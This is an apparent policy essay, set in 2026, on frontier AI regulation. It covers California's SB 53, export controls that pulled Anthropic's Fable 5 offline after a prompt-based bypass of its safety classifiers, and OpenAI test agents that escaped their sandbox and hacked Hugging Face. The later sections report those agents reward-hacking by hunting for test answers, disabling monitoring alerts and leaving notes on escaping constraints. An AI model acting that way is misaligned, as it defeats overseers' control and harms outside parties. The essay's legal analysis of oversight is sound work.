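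A rule on frontier models could quickly become outdated. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definition of a frontier model every year, because training compute may stop being a good guide to which models are dangerous. If lawmakers doubt that they can identify the right models for long, they have reason to be careful about prescribing how to build them.

SB 53 still disappointed critics. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The state's strategy is to collect evidence from incident reports before writing better rules, but the law's high thresholds make reports less likely. If companies have to report little beyond injuries, disasters and deception, the state may not learn enough to write those rules.

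Uncertainty about standards is also a weaker reason not to let regulators stop a model in an emergency. The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways without telling it how to design its software, and lawmakers could have given an agency a similar power over models without prescribing a particular test.

A power to suspend models would carry risks. The DMV can draw on long experience of how vehicles should behave on the road, but officials judging a model would have much less to compare it with. They might stop a useful model over a harmless fault, or misunderstand a dangerous one and leave it running. These risks are a reason to limit the power, for example to short suspensions with quick court review, but not clearly a reason to withhold it.

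The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, proposed that developers who published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves other legal duties in place.

### California's measures of 2026

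By early October 2026, Newsom had signed two bills intended to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order to speed up oversight of AI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

The research order revisits an idea from SB 1047, which two years earlier would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Research is a sensible step if nobody knows how to build a reliable switch for agents that run on many computers at once. But even with a working switch, someone would need the authority to order a developer to use it, and research does not provide that authority.

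### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) lists three of the ways federal opponents have tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025, House leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws in a budget bill, but Congress removed it in July. In September, the Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could use its authority over telecommunications against such laws, and Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that it could not. In November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to put a ban in the annual defence bill.

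President Trump then signed an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. None of these efforts appears to have displaced any of the three frontier laws by the start of December 2026. They may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws, but that is harder to measure.

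California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would also expect the federal rule to include independent audits. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it is unlikely to qualify. If Congress wrote an equivalent binding rule, developers would file one report instead of three, but there would still be no agency with the power to suspend a model.

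## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn under export controls

None of the three state laws lets an agency suspend a frontier model. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export controls to force Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, to withdraw two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours.

Export controls were a borrowed power, meaning one that lawmakers wrote for a different purpose. Congress wrote them to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and the controls include no general test for whether a product is safe.

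### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safeguards were important for preventing public misuse of the same abilities.

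A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required that approval. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence, as Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) notes.

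Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to use prompts to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, published in the newsletter keepingpacenews, reports that Amazon told senior officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order. Anthropic could apply through an online portal, and the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

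Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. His connection failed at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Mondaq puts the deadline for compliance at 90 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's log unless officials let the deadline pass.

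### How access came back

Anthropic's staff held online meetings with officials and visited the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that partly lifted the controls. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to approved organisations on a list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

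The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the models. They could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick's post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump's executive order had disclaimed any requirement for such approval.

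*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company publicly offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for research. Some of this continued existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

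### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the bypass. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, so the episode is more like a defect discovered in testing than a robotaxi crash. Most public information about the weakness comes from people with a stake in the argument.

Anthropic says that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had only got Fable 5 to answer requests that were probably harmless, which the company had blocked as a safety margin.

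Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would be valuable support because the Commerce Department issued the order, but the report of it also comes from Anthropic.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises part of the government's side, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin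 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Both accounts of the company's behaviour could be true. If Anthropic believed the finding was trivial, it had little reason to withdraw a new product, and officials who thought the finding was serious would have found its refusal reckless. The main dispute is over what the bypass let people do. Anthropic has at least described its tests and named the models it used, whereas the government has published no technical evidence.

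Officials may have had information they could not publish. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

### The provisions behind the letter

Commerce did not publish the letter, so the first lawyers to write about it had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed to Commerce's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Commerce had probably sent an "is informed" letter but could not say under which provision. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access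 to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, and Lutnick had cited two provisions, neither about weapons of mass destruction.

One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

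The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency, tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military-intelligence use or with a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. It can do this through a private "is informed" letter, which binds the company at once, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

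Lutnick's order also relied on the deemed-export rule, which is how it could apply to people already in the United States, including Anthropic's own researchers. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an American firm that shows a restricted chip design to an Indian engineer in California may need the same licence as if it were sending the design to India. The rule does not cover permanent residents.

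Section 744.22 concerns a defined group of countries, but Lutnick's ban covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement under that section unprecedented, though the law firm accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk.

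Commerce may also have skipped the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority allowed him to bypass it.

### Is using a model an export?

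The most important legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. The weights stay on the company's computers, which take in customers' requests and send back answers. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is a considerable stretch to treat a chat with Fable 5 as one.

BIS's past statements support the objection. In 2016 it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside export controls if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought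 Commerce lacked the power. The bill doesn't prove that Commerce lacked it, since legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Commerce has two plausible replies. One is that the models' answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, and Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count. But Lutnick's licence requirement applied to the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

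The other reply is that access to a model may be nearly as good as possession if foreigners can copy much of its ability through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the argument. But the mere possibility of reconstruction has not been enough to trigger the deemed-export rule in the past. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

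Commerce had a stronger legal case for controlling the weights, because giving them to a foreign employee probably does count as releasing technology. But a control limited to weights would have left Fable 5 available to the public. Judging by the published arguments, the part of the order that shut the model down had the weakest legal basis.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It would have risked prosecution if it had restored access before a court ruled in its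 favor, so the order kept the models offline during the talks even though its legal basis was doubtful.

### Missing reasons and an earlier dispute

In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not give the facts behind it. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. That made it harder to know what repair would satisfy the officials, and other developers could not tell whether their models might face the same controls.

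Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, distinguishes two tests that Commerce might have been applying. An incremental-risk test considers whether a model lets adversaries do more than they already could with other tools. Under a capability-based test, a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models have it too. Anthropic's claim about weaker models would be a strong defence under the first test but nearly irrelevant under the second. Lutnick did not say which test he was using.

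Because the order came without reasons, it also encouraged suspicion about the motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by putting the company on a national-security blacklist, which Anthropic was still fighting in court when the letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

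The export controls do not appear to have been retaliation against Anthropic. Hegseth's reaction shows hostility in the Pentagon, but Lutnick runs the Commerce Department. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm, and Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be surprisingly lenient if it wanted to punish the company. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, so its concern was not confined to one company.

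Even so, Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. Sacks says that Anthropic had first turned down a request, which would explain the difference. If Anthropic had not turned one down, the suspicion of unequal treatment is much harder to answer. The House members asked Lutnick when officials had first contacted Anthropic and whether they had given it a chance to fix the problem before he sent the letter.

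### The case for acting

The best defence of the order is that a mistaken shutdown is easier to undo than the spread of a capability, which is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete. As Hoefer puts it, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". If a foreign intelligence service had used the bypass to find a serious flaw in a power grid's software, withdrawing Fable 5 a month later would not have taken that knowledge back. A mistaken shutdown costs Anthropic revenue and disrupts its customers, but the company can switch the model on again.

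Export law was also a more plausible choice than it may sound. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, sets out the government's case that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Commerce had few alternatives, since the June executive order was voluntary and, if Sacks is right, officials had already tried asking.

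This defence holds only if Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were sound, a foreign spy who lost access on Friday night could have done the same work with another model the next day. The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who protect computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

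A pause of a few days while CAISI checked Amazon's findings would have been easy to justify, but eighteen days without published evidence is harder to defend. Some of the later part of that time did go into building and testing the new classifier.

### Compared with a permit suspension

Commerce stopped Anthropic about as abruptly as the California DMV can stop a robotaxi operator. The two powers differ more in what happens next.

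| | Export order against Anthropic | Immediate suspension by the California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and technology essential to national security | Grounds such as an imminent hazard or misrepresented safety information |
| Notice | No formal notice; the letter was confidential and took effect at once | None for an immediate order; 30 days for most other violations |
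| Right to contest | A licence application or a lawsuit; any other route was unclear to members of Congress | A hearing within 21 days of a request |
| Terms of return | Commitments negotiated in private, with a right to reimpose controls | The DMV must lift the order once the company has addressed the deficiencies |

The DMV judges how a company's cars behave and how honestly the company reports on them, and the company can collect evidence on both. Anthropic could show that its new classifier blocked the bypass, but it could not easily disprove a fear about foreign spies, because any intelligence on them was held by officials.

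A suspended robotaxi operator also has a known way to ask for a review. In an August letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators were still asking the administration what notice a developer would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and how it could appeal. They wanted Congress to write a public framework for such decisions. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

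Under both kinds of authority, a company may not know exactly what will satisfy the regulator, as Cruise found in 2023. Anthropic's wait was shorter than Cruise's. Private bargaining can be quick when both sides want a deal. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted one because a long ban might have reduced confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### The limits of a borrowed power

The Fable 5 case shows that the federal government can get a frontier model taken offline within hours, without an AI statute or a judge's order. This was practical because Anthropic kept the weights and controlled access. Commerce could not have done the same to a model whose weights anyone could download, since copies would have kept running on other people's computers.

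The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If it had been able to, American citizens could have kept using the model, including criminals who used the bypass. This is an odd result for a safety measure, but Commerce had to work within export law, which regulates transfers to foreigners. According to Mondaq, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A second order of the same kind might therefore block far fewer users.

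The threat of another order may be useful to the government even if Commerce never sends one. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. It complied but objected that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Nobody outside those talks can tell how much the export order influenced OpenAI, but a company in its position would have found a White House request harder to refuse after Anthropic's shutdown than before it.

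Export controls are poorly suited to harm that involves no foreign user. If a model gave an American teenager dangerous advice, the Commerce Department would struggle to describe the problem as an export. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so there was no customer, foreign or American, to cut off. No federal agency appears to have issued a stop order.

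## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an intrusion by AI agents, then investigations and a lawsuit

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. No American authority appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI halted some of its training on its own terms before California sued the company on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended.

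### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally make them refuse. The test environment was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but the models found one. Nobody had told them to attack another company, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

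Many news reports called the agents "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the word hides the difference between autonomy and a badly designed reward on an assigned task, Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported. The difference affects who is to blame. "Rogue" suggests an accident that nobody could have prevented, but if a model will exploit any gap that raises its score, the developer has to close the gaps and watch the model.

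Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had escaped only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

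The authorities therefore heard about the attack quickly, but mostly because the victim was a technically skilled company that noticed it and published what it knew. Another intrusion took much longer to become public. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The BBC and The New York Times reported the intrusion on 23 September.

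### Below SB 53's threshold

SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

KQED gives a second reason, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less certain, because the exclusion is in the clause about models that deceive their developers and covers tests designed to provoke deception, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors during the evaluation, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company might have had to report it even though nobody was injured.

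In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This looks closer to what the deception clause covers. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so the public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI sent one to the state.

A lower threshold would have made little difference to what California knew about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, and it disclosed the attack publicly sooner than that. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office was investigating because one of the attacks had become public. If Hugging Face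 had not noticed the intrusion, the state might not have known to ask.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask, since a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors, but that doesn't make the request a bad idea.

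In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) says California still has to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack is a good example of the problem, because SB 53 was supposed to collect exactly this kind of evidence but did not require it.

### The states investigate

In early August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records of the incident. They objected that the company had run the test without its usual safeguards. They also cited a Reuters report that the agent had left notes for future versions about how to "free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints", according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

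Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, who joined the coalition, announced its view that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to the states. The California DMV used similar words about Waymo in November, when it found an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV used its finding to take driverless cars off freeways the same day, while the attorneys general could only use theirs to support a demand for information.

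Alabama's Attorney General went further on 24 August, announcing a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta's investigation became public in early September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates his subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Bonta's complaint refers to "subpoenas", so both dates may be right.

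Bonta says OpenAI then obstructed him. According to the complaint, the company answered with a little public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. He says it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. It did disclose that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but investigators can learn very little from that total about what happened each time.

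The DMV can suspend a robotaxi operator's permit if the operator fails to answer its questions, but an attorney general who gets an inadequate answer to a subpoena has to ask a court to enforce it. Bonta's lawsuit gives his office another way to get the documents, because each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant evidence from the other.

### The federal government and Australia

On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, although the attack has presumably given the FTC more to look into. The FTC can demand documents and bring cases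 over deceptive practices, but it would ordinarily have to win a case or reach a settlement before it could make OpenAI change its testing.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

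The accord could still matter in court. If a company tells the public that an outside auditor checks its safety controls but never hires one, an attorney general could call the statement deceptive. California is making that kind of argument about OpenAI's earlier promises. But such a claim works only when a company has said something false, so it is no use against one that leaves the accord or promises very little.

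The intrusion in Australia involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and led to a parliamentary hearing. A hearing can embarrass a company and put its answers on the record, but members of parliament cannot use one to change how a company in San Francisco tests its models. An AI agent can cause harm in a country whose authorities have no practical control over the computers it runs on. Robotaxi regulators rarely have this difficulty. In California, a Waymo car that injures someone does so in the state that licenses it.

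### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed a 31-page complaint, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The first of the complaint's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices. OpenAI had said it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. He also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that swarms of agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical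 systems.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta, in a statement, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control of agents during testing, and IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but Bonta says he cannot tell how serious they were because OpenAI will not give him the details.

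California wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

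The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted every customer who saw a misleading safety statement, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. Profits are harder to estimate because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models when they escaped.

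### Two laws the complaint does not lead with

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, although the alleged misleading statements and broken internal policies resemble violations of that law. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

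Bonta had a practical reason to prefer the general laws. He wants OpenAI to change how it tests models. Under SB 53 he can seek fines but not an injunction, and a fine would not require that change.

OpenAI also made a binding agreement with Bonta in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. According to Shopifreaks, the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. This is probably the closest thing California has to a permit condition for a frontier developer. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state could try to enforce it without having to persuade a judge that unsafe AI testing is a nuisance.

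It is unclear why the agreement is not more prominent. OpenAI may have complied with it, since a company can hold every required committee meeting and still run a badly secured test. Bonta may also plan to use it later. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has urged him to revisit the agreement and assess whether the OpenAI Foundation provides independent oversight.

### What the state must prove

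The claim about misleading statements is probably easier to prove. The state can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with evidence from its logs and staff. A public prosecutor generally has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, not that a customer lost money. OpenAI could reply that it described its safeguards accurately, and that a safeguard can exist and still fail.

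For the nuisance claim, the state must show that the conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online. A typical nuisance, such as factory smoke, affects everyone nearby at once, but OpenAI's agents entered particular systems, so the state has to rely heavily on the danger to everyone else with a connected computer.

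OpenAI could argue that its hacking tests benefit the public by showing how dangerous a model is before its release. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not justify running them in an insecure environment, because OpenAI could have learned the same things from a properly contained test. If the state can show that better containment was practical, this argument would do little to help OpenAI.

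The two sides will also probably argue about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable", and this has some support from Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, who told KQED that models breaking through infrastructure to reach their objectives was a topic of their work at the company. But the agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could reasonably say that it anticipated the general danger but not this particular route. The flaw does not explain why OpenAI needed Hugging Face to tell it that hundreds of its agents were loose, so its failure to monitor them may be harder to defend than their escape.

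### How long the case could take

Bonta does not appear to have asked for an order that would bind OpenAI before trial. He can still file for a preliminary injunction, which courts can grant fairly quickly. California sued Uber and Lyft under the Unfair Competition Law in May 2020 over how they classified their drivers, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction that August, about 14 weeks later. An appeals court then put it on hold while the companies appealed.

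Without an interim order, the wait could be much longer. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000. The case, which eventually rested on the claim that lead paint in homes was a public nuisance, went to trial in 2013 and settled in 2019. It was unusually slow and concerned products sold many decades earlier, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But OpenAI's models change every few months, so even a two-year case could end with an order about testing methods the company had already abandoned.

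A settlement could come at any time, and it might be more useful than a judgment. A judge who ordered "secure" testing would have to define "secure" and then decide whether OpenAI had complied. In a settlement, the state could ask for regular incident reports and outside inspections, much as federal regulators did with Cruise. OpenAI would have more reason to agree if it wanted to resolve the uncertainty before selling shares to the public.

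### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state seemed to be targeting only his company for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

He has a point about the wider problem. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police and another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

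But Bonta had good reasons to start with OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI had admitted to dozens of other losses of control. Bonta has also said he is watching whether the rest of the industry obeys the law, so he may act against other companies too. He can sue more easily than the nonprofits, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must normally show that they lost money or property.

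Every laboratory has this problem, which could help either side at trial. OpenAI can argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably, while the state can argue that OpenAI knew containment was unreliable and went ahead anyway.

A better objection is that the lawsuit may discourage developers from disclosing failures. Bonta's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, such as the count of more than 80 and the October report about agents disabling monitoring. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. A competitor that has said nothing gives prosecutors much less to quote, and its lawyers may conclude that silence is safer. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this problem, which is another reason to lower SB 53's threshold.

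California's suit is also new in asking a court to supervise experiments inside OpenAI, before there is a product. The company already faced suits from at least eight states over harm from ChatGPT, a product that people use, and Florida's suit in June included a public nuisance claim, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

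### OpenAI's pauses

In July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI compared the attack to a food-poisoning outbreak in which a lettuce producer with a suspected link had withdrawn its lettuce while federal officials investigated. He complained that OpenAI was admitting it did not know whether its models would do this again. Over the next two months, the company stopped a good deal of its work.

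| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | One unreleased model | It had escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub |
| 7 August | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet tighter controls | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | A safety review after the Hugging Face attack |
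| By 25 September | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

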